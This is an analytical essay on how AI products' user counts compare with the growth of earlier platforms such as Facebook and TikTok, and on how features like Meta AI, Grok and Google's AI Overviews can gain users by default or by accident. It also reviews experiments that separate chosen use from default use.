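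The time TikTok took to reach a billion users also depends on which users count as its own. In August 2018 its owner merged it with Musical.ly, a similar app, and TikTok inherited that app's audience. Leaving out the inherited users would push TikTok's billion later, and measuring from Musical.ly's launch in 2014 would lengthen its time to about seven years. But the count also leaves out Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which is older than the international app and has hundreds of millions of users of its own. Counting Douyin and TikTok as one product would give an earlier billion, possibly early enough to beat ChatGPT. Since these choices could lengthen or shorten TikTok's time, the safest description is that it reached a billion users about as fast as ChatGPT.

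Facebook's and Instagram's loose early registration counts are a smaller problem. They can distort the start of a growth curve and therefore the time to 100 million, but they don't affect the time to a billion, because both companies were reporting monthly active users by then. Facebook's date for reaching a billion is the best documented of the four. The Next Web (2012) reported that a company fact sheet puts it at 12:45 p.m. Pacific time on September 14, 2012. That is shortly after the end of June, when Facebook had 955 million monthly users, according to Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook*.

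### Facebook's slow start

Facebook's 103 months need the largest correction. When the company announced its billion, Associated Press (2012) published a list of its active users over the years:

| Date | Active users |
|---|---|
| End of 2004 | 1 million |
| End of 2005 | 5.5 million |
| End of 2006 | 12 million |
| October 2007 | 50 million |
| August 2008 | 100 million |
| April 2009 | 200 million |
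| February 2010 | 400 million |
| July 2010 | 500 million |
| July 2011 | 750 million |

Facebook took nearly three years to reach 12 million users, while ChatGPT had a million within five days, according to Fortune (2023). Facebook restricted who could join for most of that time, which mostly explains its low numbers for 2004 and 2005. It began as a site for Harvard students, spread to other universities and then to schools and some workplaces, and did not open to everyone aged 13 or over until September 2006.

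Facebook took 72 months to reach a billion users if we count from its opening to the public, instead of 103. CTV News may have used that starting point when it said Facebook reached a billion "six years after launching its social network", which is wrong if the launch was in February 2004. Counted from the public opening, Facebook was still much slower than ChatGPT and TikTok but faster than Instagram, which took 92 months from the release of an app that anyone with an iPhone could download.

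Starting the count in September 2006 favors Facebook, though, because by then it already had perhaps ten million users, a finished product, and a reputation among students that made other people curious. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI had models and some developers as customers, but no existing audience for a chatbot. The fair figure for Facebook is somewhere between 72 and 103 months, and its position relative to ChatGPT is the same anywhere in that range.

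### Shares of the people online

These are all times to reach a fixed number of people, and the Bass model showed how much that favours products launched into larger markets. In November, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that compiles internet statistics, estimated that 6.3 billion people are online in 2026 (ITU, 2026). YouthWorker, crediting USA Today, gives 2.5 billion for 2012.

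| | Users | People online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, September 2012 | 1 billion | 2.5 billion | 40% |
| ChatGPT, August 2026 | 1 billion | 6.3 billion | 16% |
| ChatGPT, autumn 2026 | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 19% |

Facebook's billion was a much larger share of the people online at the time than ChatGPT's is now. To match that share, ChatGPT would need about 2.5 billion users, more than twice as many as it has. TikTok's and Instagram's billions were also larger shares than ChatGPT's, because fewer people were online in 2021 and 2018 than in 2026. With 6.3 billion people online, the share using ChatGPT in a given week was closer to one in six than to the one in eight that The Next Web reported in the summer of 2026. One in eight is about right as a share of the world's population.

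The shares compare how far each product had got when it reached a billion users, which took Facebook more than twice as long. Comparing their speeds requires measuring how long each took to reach the same share. ChatGPT reached 16% of people online after 44 months. Facebook had 400 million users in February 2010, six years after it began at Harvard. That is 16% of 2.5 billion, but fewer people than that were online in 2010, so Facebook must have passed 16% somewhat earlier. After its first 44 months, though, it had only 50 million users, and far more than a billion people were already online, so ChatGPT still reached 16% sooner after launch than Facebook did.

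ChatGPT loses that lead if the comparison both corrects for population and leaves out the years before Facebook opened to the public. Facebook reached 16% of the online population by February 2010 at the latest, about 41 months after opening. ChatGPT took 44 months to reach that share by its weekly count and about 42 by a monthly one. So once anyone could join, Facebook spread through the online population at least as fast as ChatGPT has. No other combination of corrections here puts Facebook level or ahead, and this one depends on a starting date that favors Facebook.

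The estimates of internet users used as denominators here are rough. ITU revises them, and recently raised its total for 2025 from 6.0 to 6.1 billion. They also count people, while the companies mostly count accounts. A larger problem is that the average person online in 2026 is harder to win as a user than the average person online in 2012. Much of the growth since then has been in poorer countries, and ITU finds that a mobile broadband subscription in a low-income country carries about a sixth as much data as one in a high-income country. Treating all 6.3 billion people online as equally likely to use a chatbot probably makes ChatGPT's adoption look a little slower than it was.

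### Growth at equal size

Another way to avoid the problem of starting dates is to compare how fast each product grew after it reached a given number of users. The table uses the Associated Press's list for Facebook and OpenAI's announcements for ChatGPT. The date when Facebook reached 800 million users, around October 2011, is interpolated from the totals for July 2011 and June 2012.

| Growth | Facebook (monthly users) | ChatGPT (weekly users) |
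|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 million | 8 months | 9 months |
| 200 to 400 million | 10 months | 6 months |
| 400 to 800 million | About 20 months | 8 months |
| 800 million to 1 billion | About 11 months | 10 months |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 49 months | 33 months |

ChatGPT grew faster than Facebook overall, gaining nearly all of its advantage between 200 and 800 million users, mostly in 2025. Facebook grew from 100 to 200 million slightly faster, and the two took almost the same time to go from 800 million to a billion.

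Mixing weekly and monthly users affects the time from 100 million to a billion more than the time from launch to a billion, because ChatGPT passed 100 million monthly users long before it passed 100 million weekly ones. UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023. It reached a billion in May or June 2026, about 40 months later, which is seven months longer than the weekly count gives. ChatGPT was still faster than Facebook, but by nine months instead of sixteen. TikTok also took about 40 months, if it reached 100 million users nine months after launch and a billion after 49. Instagram took about 62 months.

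ChatGPT gained most of its lead over Facebook early. By monthly counts, it reached a billion users about 61 months sooner after launch than Facebook did, and it had gained 52 of those months by the time it reached 100 million. Facebook was closed to most of the public for more than half of the 54 months it took to reach 100 million, while ChatGPT was open, free and needed only a web browser from the first day. ChatGPT clearly took off faster than Facebook, but these counts don't establish that people kept adopting it much faster after that.

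Two products with the same number of users can also be at different points on the diffusion curve. At 400 million users, Facebook had reached at least 16% of the people online and ChatGPT about 7%, so ChatGPT had more room left to grow. The two can be compared at about 16%, although ChatGPT reached that share only four months ago. Facebook grew by 25% in the five months after February 2010. ChatGPT grew by at least 20% between August and early December 2026, with all of the announced growth coming before October. The monthly rates are almost the same, a little under 5%.

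## AI features built into products people already use

Meta AI reached a billion monthly users 20 months after its launch, less than half the time ChatGPT took to reach a billion weekly or monthly users. The obvious explanation is that Meta had put the assistant inside its existing apps, and the release dates support this. Meta released a separate Meta AI app on April 29, 2025, according to iAfrica. A day later, Meta (2025) reported "almost 1 billion monthly actives" for the assistant. The new app can have added very little to that total, so nearly all of those people must have used Meta AI elsewhere, mostly in apps they had installed to talk to friends.

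People who use an embedded AI feature may want it, but the feature can also gain users who never chose it.

### How an embedded feature gains a user

When a person does something they were going to do anyway, such as typing into a search box, the app passes the action to an AI model, and the company's server logs a request. At the end of the month, the company counts every account with at least one logged request, though the log doesn't record whether the person wanted the model to run.

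AI Overviews appear without the person choosing to use AI. Someone who searched for a train time may read the summary or scroll past it.

Use of an AI assistant through a shared search bar is harder to classify. In Meta's apps, people use the same box to look for a friend or an old message and to ask Meta AI questions. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, a statistical overview of internet use, excludes Meta AI inside these apps from its count of AI users, on the grounds that such use is indistinguishable from ordinary searching. OpenAI counts only people who send a message, which excludes anyone who opens ChatGPT by mistake. But if an app sends everything typed in a shared bar to the assistant, the same rule would count someone who was only searching for a friend's name.

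Someone aiming for the button that starts a new chat can hit the assistant's icon next to it by mistake, then close the window. That person counts as a user if the company counts everyone who opens the assistant, but not if it counts only people who write to it.

A company can also change which product an existing button opens. Google has been replacing its older voice assistant, Google Assistant, with Gemini on Android phones, so the button that used to open Assistant now opens Gemini. Someone who has set kitchen timers by voice for years can become a Gemini user without changing what they do. Their use is deliberate, but they formed the habit before Gemini existed, so counting them as a new adopter would be misleading. When Google announced that Gemini had reached a billion users, it left open whether requests like these count toward that figure.

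### How few accidents it takes

Suppose 3.5 billion people each use a search bar 20 times a month, and 1% of those uses trigger the AI by accident. The chance that a person triggers it at least once in the month is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The AI feature would then have about 640 million monthly active users, even if nobody used it intentionally.

The total is so high because a monthly count includes anyone who triggers the feature even once. The 3.5 billion people make 70 billion searches and trigger the feature by accident 700 million times, and nearly every accidental trigger comes from someone who hasn't had one yet that month. If the company required three triggers in a month instead of one, it would count only about 3.5 million people.

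These figures assume that everyone searches equally often and that one accident doesn't make another more likely. Real accidents probably cluster, because some people tap less accurately or have a phone with a badly placed button. In the last column of the table, the total is still 700 million accidents, but they all happen to one person in five, who triggers the AI by mistake in 5% of searches.

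| Who counts as a user | Accidents spread evenly | Accidents confined to one person in five |
|---|---|---|
| At least one trigger in the month | 640 million | 450 million |
| At least two triggers in the month | 59 million | 185 million |
| At least three triggers in the month | 3.5 million | 53 million |
| At least one trigger on an average day | 23 million | 23 million |

Clustering lowers the monthly total somewhat, but it also makes the three-trigger rule a much weaker filter, because the same people keep triggering the feature by accident. The rule would also drop everyone who deliberately asked only one or two questions that month, and the Reuters Institute's survey suggests that many people use chatbots about that often. A daily count avoids most of the inflation without excluding these people, since an accident makes someone a user for one day instead of thirty.

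The rates in the example are invented. At five searches a month instead of 20, an accident rate of 1% would produce about 170 million users, not 640 million. Outsiders don't know how often people search in Meta's apps or hit the assistant by mistake, so the example can't show that Meta AI's billion is mostly accidental. But the idea isn't far-fetched, because at 20 searches a month, an accident rate of 1.7%, or about one search in 60, would produce a billion monthly users with no deliberate use.

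### Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a useful example because its owner has published both a broad count and a narrow one. xAI also owned X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and Grok is built into it. xAI (2026) reported approximately 600 million monthly active users "across the 𝕏 and Grok apps" when it announced a $20 billion funding round on January 6, 2026. The wording is accurate, but a reader skimming the announcement could easily take it to mean that 600 million people were using xAI's AI.

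SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI that February and then prepared to sell shares to the public, which meant filing a prospectus with US regulators. It filed one in May and amended it in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives these figures:

| Date | Monthly users of X and Grok combined | Of whom used Grok's AI features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
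| December 31, 2025 | 520 million | 89 million | 17% |
| March 31, 2026 | 550 million | 117 million | 21% |

Six days before xAI announced 600 million users, about 89 million people had used its AI in the previous month, roughly one-seventh of the number announced.

The combined total was also 80 million lower than xAI had claimed. Social Media Today points out that X had repeatedly claimed 600 million monthly users over the previous two years, so the January figure may not have been a new measurement. Different counting methods could also explain the gap. SpaceX counts only people with a registered account who used X or Grok at least once in 30 days, and it tries to count people who use both only once by matching sign-ins. If xAI included visitors without accounts, or added the two audiences together, it would have got a higher number without making anything up.

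SpaceX also reports in the prospectus that about 1.3 billion "supported accounts" were active on X or Grok over twelve months, eleven times the number of people who used Grok's AI features in a month. The company warns that the total may include fake, spam and bot accounts.

Even the narrow count is easy to misread. Social Media Today's estimate that about 21% of X users use Grok is too high, because the 550 million includes people who use Grok but never open X. If half of Grok's 117 million users never opened X, for example, the share would be only about 12%. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X*, an analysis of app data, finds that Grok gets some users from X but is mostly building its own audience, and that people abandon Grok at a high rate.

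In the 117 million figure, someone who taps a Grok button on a post once, out of curiosity, still counts as much as someone who uses the chatbot every day. Kyle Poyar, a specialist in how AI companies make money, told Osmonbekov (*Top analyst*, 2026) that people who don't use Grok at least weekly will probably never pay for it, and only 1.6% were paying.

However, combined counts can also understate how fast use of the AI is growing. Between December and March, the combined total grew by 6%, while the number of people using Grok's AI features grew by 31%.

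### Meta AI and Muse

Meta AI's figure of one billion users is more meaningful than xAI's 600 million because it counts people who used the assistant, not everyone who opened Facebook or WhatsApp. Meta's apps had about 3.5 billion daily users in September 2025, so most people who used the apps were not counted as Meta AI users.

Meta AI had 500 million monthly users in September 2024 and 1 billion by May 2025 (McKay, *Meta AI Hits 1 Billion Users*). Growth in Meta's apps can't account for the doubling. Fortune (2024) reported that the apps had 3.27 billion daily users in June 2024, which means that their audience grew by only about 7% in the following fifteen months. The totals don't show whether a larger share of people wanted the assistant or Meta put it in front of more of them.

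Zuckerberg announced the billion-user figure for Meta AI at a shareholder meeting but, as iAfrica noted, did not clarify how many people actively used the chatbot and how many encountered it passively inside other apps. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls the figure "alleged" and warns that some of these users may have triggered the chatbot only once, by accident. It also doubts the figure because Meta AI came far behind ChatGPT and Gemini in Epoch AI's own US poll. It acknowledges that the poll is weak evidence, because Meta is strongest in countries where most people use WhatsApp, and the United States isn't one of them.

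There is also evidence that many people use Meta AI deliberately. Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) reports that people had created more than 20 billion images with the company's products, which they are unlikely to have done by accident. We can't tell from the total how many people made them, since it could be a billion people making 20 each or 50 million making 400 each. On the same call, Zuckerberg said that use of Meta AI rises when the company improves the underlying models. If he is right, that is quite good evidence of deliberate use, because better answers wouldn't make people open the assistant by mistake more often.

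In July 2026 Zuckerberg said that the number of people interacting with Meta AI each day had risen by 60% since the company rebuilt the assistant around a new model, Muse Spark (Meta, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). Accidental use inflates a daily count less than a monthly one, so this is in some ways better evidence of interest than the earlier figure of a billion monthly users. But he didn't give a new total, so the rise could be from 50 million people to 80 million or from 300 million to 480 million. And if the rebuilt assistant was also easier to find in the apps, some of the increase may be due to easier access rather than the new model.

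Muse, the agent that Meta launched that September, differs in that people have to set it up. Many also connect it to their email, calendar and other services, so few can become users without noticing. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by late October, and about 25% of them, or roughly 2.5 million, used it on any given day, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). The headline of *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the people who had set up Muse as people who had used it. The difference is small, because anyone who sets up an agent has presumably tried it, but the wording makes a cumulative total sound like a current audience.

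Meta has more detailed figures than it announces. Internal data described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, from a few weeks after the launch, showed that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it "in some way." The extra million or so may have used it deliberately, because an agent can keep working without a new prompt and its owner may only check the results. The figures show that Meta separates prompting from looser kinds of use for one AI product. It could presumably do the same for Meta AI, and a count of people who typed a question into the assistant's own chat window would resolve much of Epoch AI's doubt.

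Comparing Muse's 10 million with Meta AI's billion would understate real demand for Meta AI, since Muse had been out for only six weeks in two countries and requires much more of its users than a chatbot does. Muse's growth also partly reflected Meta's promotion. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports Sensor Tower estimates that the app passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days, which only 11 other apps had done, and that Meta devoted 39% of its advertising spending in the first weeks of October to Muse. A company with a large audience can promote both standalone apps and embedded features, but people still have to install a standalone app.

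### Google's three products and Microsoft's Copilot

Three Google AI products reach very large numbers of people, but they differ in how deliberately people use them. AI Overviews, which has more than 2.5 billion monthly users, appears without anyone asking for it. People have to switch to AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Google Search, but this takes only one tap on a page they already have open. The Gemini app is a chatbot like ChatGPT, but the assistant button on many Android phones also opens it.

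These audiences overlap heavily, so adding them would count many people two or three times. Choosing one isn't straightforward either. Google could truthfully claim 2.5 billion AI users or 1 billion, depending on which audience it chose. DataReportal counts the Gemini app as a standalone AI tool but doesn't count AI Overviews as one.

Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, collected the figures for the Gemini app that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had given with its quarterly results:

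| Quarter | Monthly users of the Gemini app |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 650 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | More than 750 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | Not stated |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 950 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | More than 1 billion |

The app's audience grew by at least 54% in a year, but by only about 5% between the last two announcements. The latest figure is a minimum, so the real increase may have been larger. Alphabet's earnings release mentions only "one billion users", while the accompanying presentation specifies that the count is monthly. Rijo found no daily figure in either document. A daily figure would be the most useful, because it would show how many of the billion use the app habitually and how many used it only once in the month.

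Outside firms' estimates of Gemini's audience are lower than Google's, in Sensor Tower's case by a wide margin. But the billion is more than a by-product of Android. Rijo also cites an estimate by the audience measurement firm Comscore that Gemini received 30% of the prompts Americans sent to seven AI assistants in June 2026, up from 17% in January. People have to ask something to send a prompt, and Google's control of Android hardly changed in those five months, so most of the increase probably reflects people choosing Gemini more often.

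Microsoft's case is confusing because the company has used the name Copilot for different products at different times. It launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023 and renamed it Copilot later that year. In January 2025, the Microsoft 365 app, which had succeeded the Office app, also became Microsoft 365 Copilot. People who opened that app to find a spreadsheet were now opening something called Copilot, even if they never used its AI. DataReportal excludes the 365 app from its Copilot figures because the app mainly supports programs such as Word and PowerPoint.

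Renaming a product is perhaps the purest way to gain users without persuading anyone, since neither the product nor its users' behavior has to change. Comparing Copilot's audience across these years requires knowing which apps each figure includes, because a change in the apps counted can affect the figures more than actual growth does.

### What became of Google+ and Threads

Google launched its social network, Google+, to people who already had accounts for Gmail, YouTube and its other services. At the end of 2012, little more than half of the network's active users were visiting the Google+ feed itself. In October 2018, Google announced that it would close the consumer version. It gave low use as one reason, saying that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds. A visit that short can be useful, for example to check a notification, but most were probably by people who had arrived by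 mistake or found nothing worth staying for.

Threads began similarly. When Meta launched it in July 2023, people could sign up with their Instagram accounts in a few taps, and more than 100 million did within a week. Few of them came back every day at first. Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that Muse's level of use, with a quarter of its users active on any given day, was more than twice Threads' initial level. If he meant the same measure for both, fewer than one in eight early Threads users were active on a typical day.

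But Threads kept growing. Fortune reported that it was approaching 200 million monthly users in July 2024, and Meta counted more than 150 million daily users in October 2025. Meta said it had more than 500 million monthly users by July 2026, and in October Zuckerberg said it had overtaken X. His claim is plausible because SpaceX's total of 550 million monthly users at the end of March includes people who used only Grok, so fewer people used X itself.

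Google+ and Threads both got their first users easily, and their early numbers were a poor guide to what followed. After eighteen months, Google+ could reasonably have seemed the better bet, with more than 500 million registered accounts. But Threads is a separate app that people had to open to use, so Meta could see quite early how many were returning, whereas Google's broadest active count included people who had never visited the network's feed. Zuckerberg also credits Meta's recommendation systems with continuing to bring Threads to people who might like it, so its 500 million users aren't a measure of unaided demand, though easy sign-up still doesn't explain why people would open an app every day for years.

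### The case for counting embedded use

Threads suggests that incidental use can still matter, because people often discover things by accident and then keep using them on purpose. Someone who opens Meta AI by mistake in January may ask it to translate a message in February and rely on it by the summer. The monthly count includes this person as one user throughout, which is misleading in January but accurate by the summer.

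A feature can be valuable even if people never deliberately started using it. Hardly anyone decided to adopt spell-checking. It came with the word processor, and many people would be annoyed to lose it. If AI spreads in the same way, a count that includes only products people sought out will miss much of its use. Epoch AI has doubts about Meta's figure of a billion users, but it thinks integration into widely used products could sustain adoption or even speed it up, and that Meta AI could reach an enormous audience if it becomes a habitual part of messaging. SpaceX's supporters similarly see Grok's place inside X as an advantage in distribution.

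Counts of standalone AI apps leave out the main audience for Meta AI, which people use more in WhatsApp than anywhere else, according to Meta. This omission probably matters most in countries where people use WhatsApp for nearly everything. Someone there who asks Meta AI for medical advice in WhatsApp every evening is a heavy user of AI, but a count of standalone apps would not include them.

DataReportal estimated in late 2025 that around 1.5 billion people could be using standalone AI tools each month, and noted that Google's AI summaries alone were already reaching more than 2 billion. The larger number is more useful for assessing the risk from errors in AI-written answers, because a wrong answer can mislead people who never asked for it. Estimates of how many people seek out AI should start with the smaller number, which is probably somewhat too low because it omits people who seek it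 out inside other apps.

Neither number measures how much people value a feature they didn't ask for. Frequent use is some evidence that they value it, but people see AI Overviews often simply because they search often. A more direct test is to take the feature away from some people, or let them switch it off, and see what they do.

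## Experiments and browsing records that separate chosen use from default use

To find out whether people want a feature that is on by default, researchers can give it to some people at random and withhold it from others, see who switches it off, or record what people do after it appears.

If users are randomly assigned to get a feature or not, a later difference between large groups is very probably due to the feature. But a feature can change behavior without any demand for it. A summary at the top of a page, for example, may stop people clicking on links even if none of them would have asked for a summary. Randomizing the default gives a better measure of demand. Both groups can use the feature, but it starts on for one group and the other has to turn it on. The gap in use between the groups shows how much use depends on the default.

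Someone who searches through the settings to turn a feature off clearly doesn't want it, but leaving it on is weaker evidence of wanting it, because the person may like the feature, may not care, or may not know it can be turned off.

Records of ordinary use are cheaper to collect than experiments and cover more people. They can distinguish a person who types a follow-up question from one who scrolls past, but people who saw the feature may have been doing something different from people who didn't. The same action can also have opposite meanings. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, a Microsoft study by Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), trained judges reviewed 6,904 search queries, partly from video recordings. Of the 1,895 queries that ended without a click, 53% had succeeded, while 6.5% of those with a click had failed. The sample overrepresents difficult sessions,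 so these aren't the rates for ordinary searching. The lack of a click is therefore weak evidence about whether someone used an AI answer.

### Paying Google users to try Bing

A large experiment on search engines shows how researchers can separate the effects of a default. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, first released as a working paper in January 2025, asked why Google has about 90% of the global search market. In spring 2024 they recruited 2,354 American desktop users from Prolific, a site for paid survey takers, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. Nearly all of them used Google, and the researchers assigned these people at random to four groups:

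| Group of Google users | What the researchers did | Bing's later share of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how browser bookmarks work | 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine people wanted and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Two-week trial | Offered money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose again | 22% |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 40% |

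(The figure for the two-week trial leaves out people whose Bing results the researchers had also altered, by reversing their order or removing ads.)

Comparing the active-choice group with the control group tests whether Google users were stuck with a search engine they didn't want. Most weren't, since only 1.2% chose to switch when they were asked directly and walked through the settings.

The two-week trial isolates the effect of inexperience with Bing. Both the trial group and the active-choice group had to choose a search engine, but only the trial group had spent time with Bing. That experience raised Bing's share from 2.5% to 22%. When the researchers asked people why they had stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

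The default-change group shows the effect of inattention, because nobody asked these people to choose again. After four weeks, 40% of their searches were still on Bing, 18 points more than in the trial group. By that comparison, people who would have gone back to Google if asked account for nearly half of Bing's remaining share. That estimate is probably too high, because 81% of the default-change group accepted the two-day offer, while only 58% of the trial group accepted $10 for two weeks. Among those who accepted, Bing's final share was 46% in the default-change group and 35% in the trial group, which brings the estimate closer to a quarter. Participants' own answers fall between the two estimates. Of those who stayed with Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

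Allcott and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to these results. They estimated the cost of switching at less than a cent per two weeks but classed 34% of users as permanently inattentive, so people stay on a default mostly because they never think about it. Many users also had weak preferences. An offer of $1 moved 31% of searches to Bing for two weeks, although 26% stayed on Google even at $25.

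If AI features work similarly, then a month after a company turns one on for everybody, some users will have come to like it and others will never have considered turning it off. Asking people beforehand whether they want the feature would understate how many would come to like it, because hardly any of these Google users wanted Bing until they had tried it. The study's numbers won't carry over to AI, because its participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and it left out phones, where many people encounter AI assistants. Switching search engines also means giving one up, whereas an AI summary appears above the links people already use.

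### What people did after a summary appeared

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center study of AI Overviews that used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 consenting US adults. They made 68,879 distinct Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview.

| What people did next | With an AI Overview | Without one |
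|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Clicked on a source cited in the overview | 1% | |

In the same records, 58% of the panel encountered AI that month through a summary in their search results, while 13% sought it out by visiting an AI tool such as ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *Study reveals web users see AI everywhere online*. The 13% figure understates chatbot use because the records cover only web browsers, not ChatGPT's phone app.

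The differences in the table don't show that the summaries caused people to click less or leave sooner, because Google doesn't show summaries at random. They appeared more often for long queries, queries that began with a question word, and queries with both a noun and a verb. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may stop after getting the number, with or without an AI summary, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website.

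Chapekis and colleagues tried to account for this with a regression that controls for the form of the query and each person's habits. Both differences remained, but the difference in session endings depended heavily on the type of query. An overview was associated with about 20 to 30% higher odds of ending the session for queries that begin with a question word, and 60 to 80% higher odds for other queries. People ended more sessions after question queries even without an overview, so part of the raw gap comes from what they were asking. The controls can't capture every difference between queries, because two questions with the same grammar can require different amounts of reading. Chapekis and colleagues say they can't make causal claims.

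Two details of the method add uncertainty. Pew collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, so it inferred whether someone had seen an overview in March from whether the same search produced one weeks later. Random mismatches would understate the difference between the two columns. Pew also counted a session as over if the person left the browser for five seconds, even if they had only switched to another app to copy down the answer.

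Google objected to the Pew study's "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Pew drew its panel from a sample of addresses designed to represent American adults, which is a better sample than most web-traffic studies have. But the panel's searches may still not be representative, since a few heavy users can make a large share of them.

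### Hiding AI Overviews from some people

A later experiment avoids the problem of different queries by hiding the overviews from some participants. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 American Chrome users through Prolific in January 2026 and observed each for up to two weeks. A browser extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed any AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search.

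About 42% of searches triggered an overview. For those searches:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The overviews cut clicks by 38% and made searches without a click a third more common. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen revise these effects slightly, to 39.8% and 34.5%. When a search triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the overviews were the only difference between them.

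The experiment also tests the main doubt about Pew's comparison, which is that people may rarely click after the kinds of query that trigger overviews, whether or not they see one. When the extension hid the overviews, people made 0.61 clicks per search on those queries, almost the same as the 0.63 that the control group made on queries without an overview. A simple comparison within the control group would therefore have been nearly right about clicks. This only partly supports Pew's figures, because overviews appeared on a much smaller share of searches in Pew's study, and the queries that triggered them then may have been more unusual.

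People do use AI Overviews, in the sense that an overview often replaces a visit to a website, but there is much less evidence that they would choose them. Over 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change to Google during the study or weren't sure. Both groups also rated their satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. But participants who didn't know the overviews were gone couldn't ask for them back, so the study can't show how many would have restored them if they had known.

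The experiment also doesn't settle whether overviews make people search more. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in July 2025 that they were driving "over 10% more queries" of the types that show them, according to *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025). Agarwal and Sen found no statistically significant change in the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise. The control group averaged 98 searches in two weeks, and people without overviews made 5 fewer, with a margin of error of plus or minus about 17. Pichai's 10% would be roughly 4 searches per person here, too few for a study of this size to detect.

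People sent to AI Mode were much less satisfied. More of them dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get Google's plain results back. Those who stayed rated their searches about 3 out of 5. This is good evidence that people don't want AI Mode for every search, such as finding a website they already know, but poor evidence about people who choose it for one difficult question, because these participants didn't choose it.

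### Trials that add an AI feature

An experiment can show whether adding AI to a search engine makes people come back more often. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) reports that when Baidu, the Chinese search company, tested a new AI search system on 1% of its traffic, daily active users rose by 1.85% relative to the old system. That is a real gain for a company of Baidu's size, but a count of AI users could have included everyone who searched with the new system, not only the additional users it attracted.

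The effect was larger at The Washington Post, which tested AI answers on its website in October and November 2024. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newspaper randomly assigned 37,561 readers when they first searched its archive, and about 10,900 of them saw an AI answer above the usual results. Those readers made 29% more searches than the others. Readers have to type each search, so this is better evidence of interest than a count of answers shown. Some of the extra searches may have come from answers that didn't help, though. The share of searches followed by another search without opening an article was 11 percentage points higher among readers with AI answers.

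Lee and colleagues also found that readers with AI answers consumed 82% more information, but this measure counts every answer the site displayed, whether or not anyone read it. A monthly user count for AI Overviews has the same weakness. Article reading per person rose by 6%. About 21% of searches ended the session in both groups. This gives some reason to doubt that AI answers explain the whole gap in session endings that Pew found, although people searching a newspaper's archive may behave differently from people using Google.

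Office workers can come to use a built-in AI assistant deliberately. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, reports a six-month trial of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom were randomly given an AI tool inside the programs they already used for email, meetings and writing. In the second half of the trial, 80% of those with access used the tool, and the users spent two fewer hours a week on email. Accidental use would be unlikely to save that much time. The 80% figure is less informative about ordinary consumers, because employers provided the tool and may have expected workers to use it.

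In February 2025 OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to everyone, including people without an account. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) compares the households this affected with Gemini users. The groups weren't randomly assigned, but the comparison accounts for changes common to people who already use AI. ChatGPT use rose. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo did not detectably fall, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a fall. Because people have to open ChatGPT to use its search, the rise suggests that they wanted the new feature and weren't using it just because it was in front of them.

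### Three counts that would show deliberate use

These studies suggest testing any AI feature with three counts. One is the number of people who come back. A company could take everyone who first used the feature in January and count how many used it again a month later, which would exclude most people who used it by accident or out of passing curiosity. This count wouldn't work for AI Overviews, because anyone who keeps using Google will keep seeing them.

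The company should therefore also count people who choose to use the assistant, either by opening it or by typing a question to it. OpenAI already does roughly this when it counts the people who send a message each week. For AI Overviews, the equivalent might be counting people who ask a follow-up question.

The last count is of people who keep using a feature once it is no longer on by default. The company would turn the feature off for a random sample of people who had used it for several weeks, tell them, and ask whether they wanted it back. People need to try the feature first and then choose, because in the Bing experiment almost everyone who chose before trying Bing refused it, and people who never had to choose often stayed with it out of inattention. Allcott and colleagues estimate that asking Chrome users to pick a search engine at installation would raise Bing's share by only 1.3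 points. They estimate that making Bing the default everywhere and asking people to choose later would lower Google's share by 15 points.

Companies can calculate the first two counts from their existing records, and Meta's internal data on Muse include the number of people who prompt it. But when Google and Meta announced a billion users for Gemini and Meta AI, neither company published a count of repeat users or of initiators.

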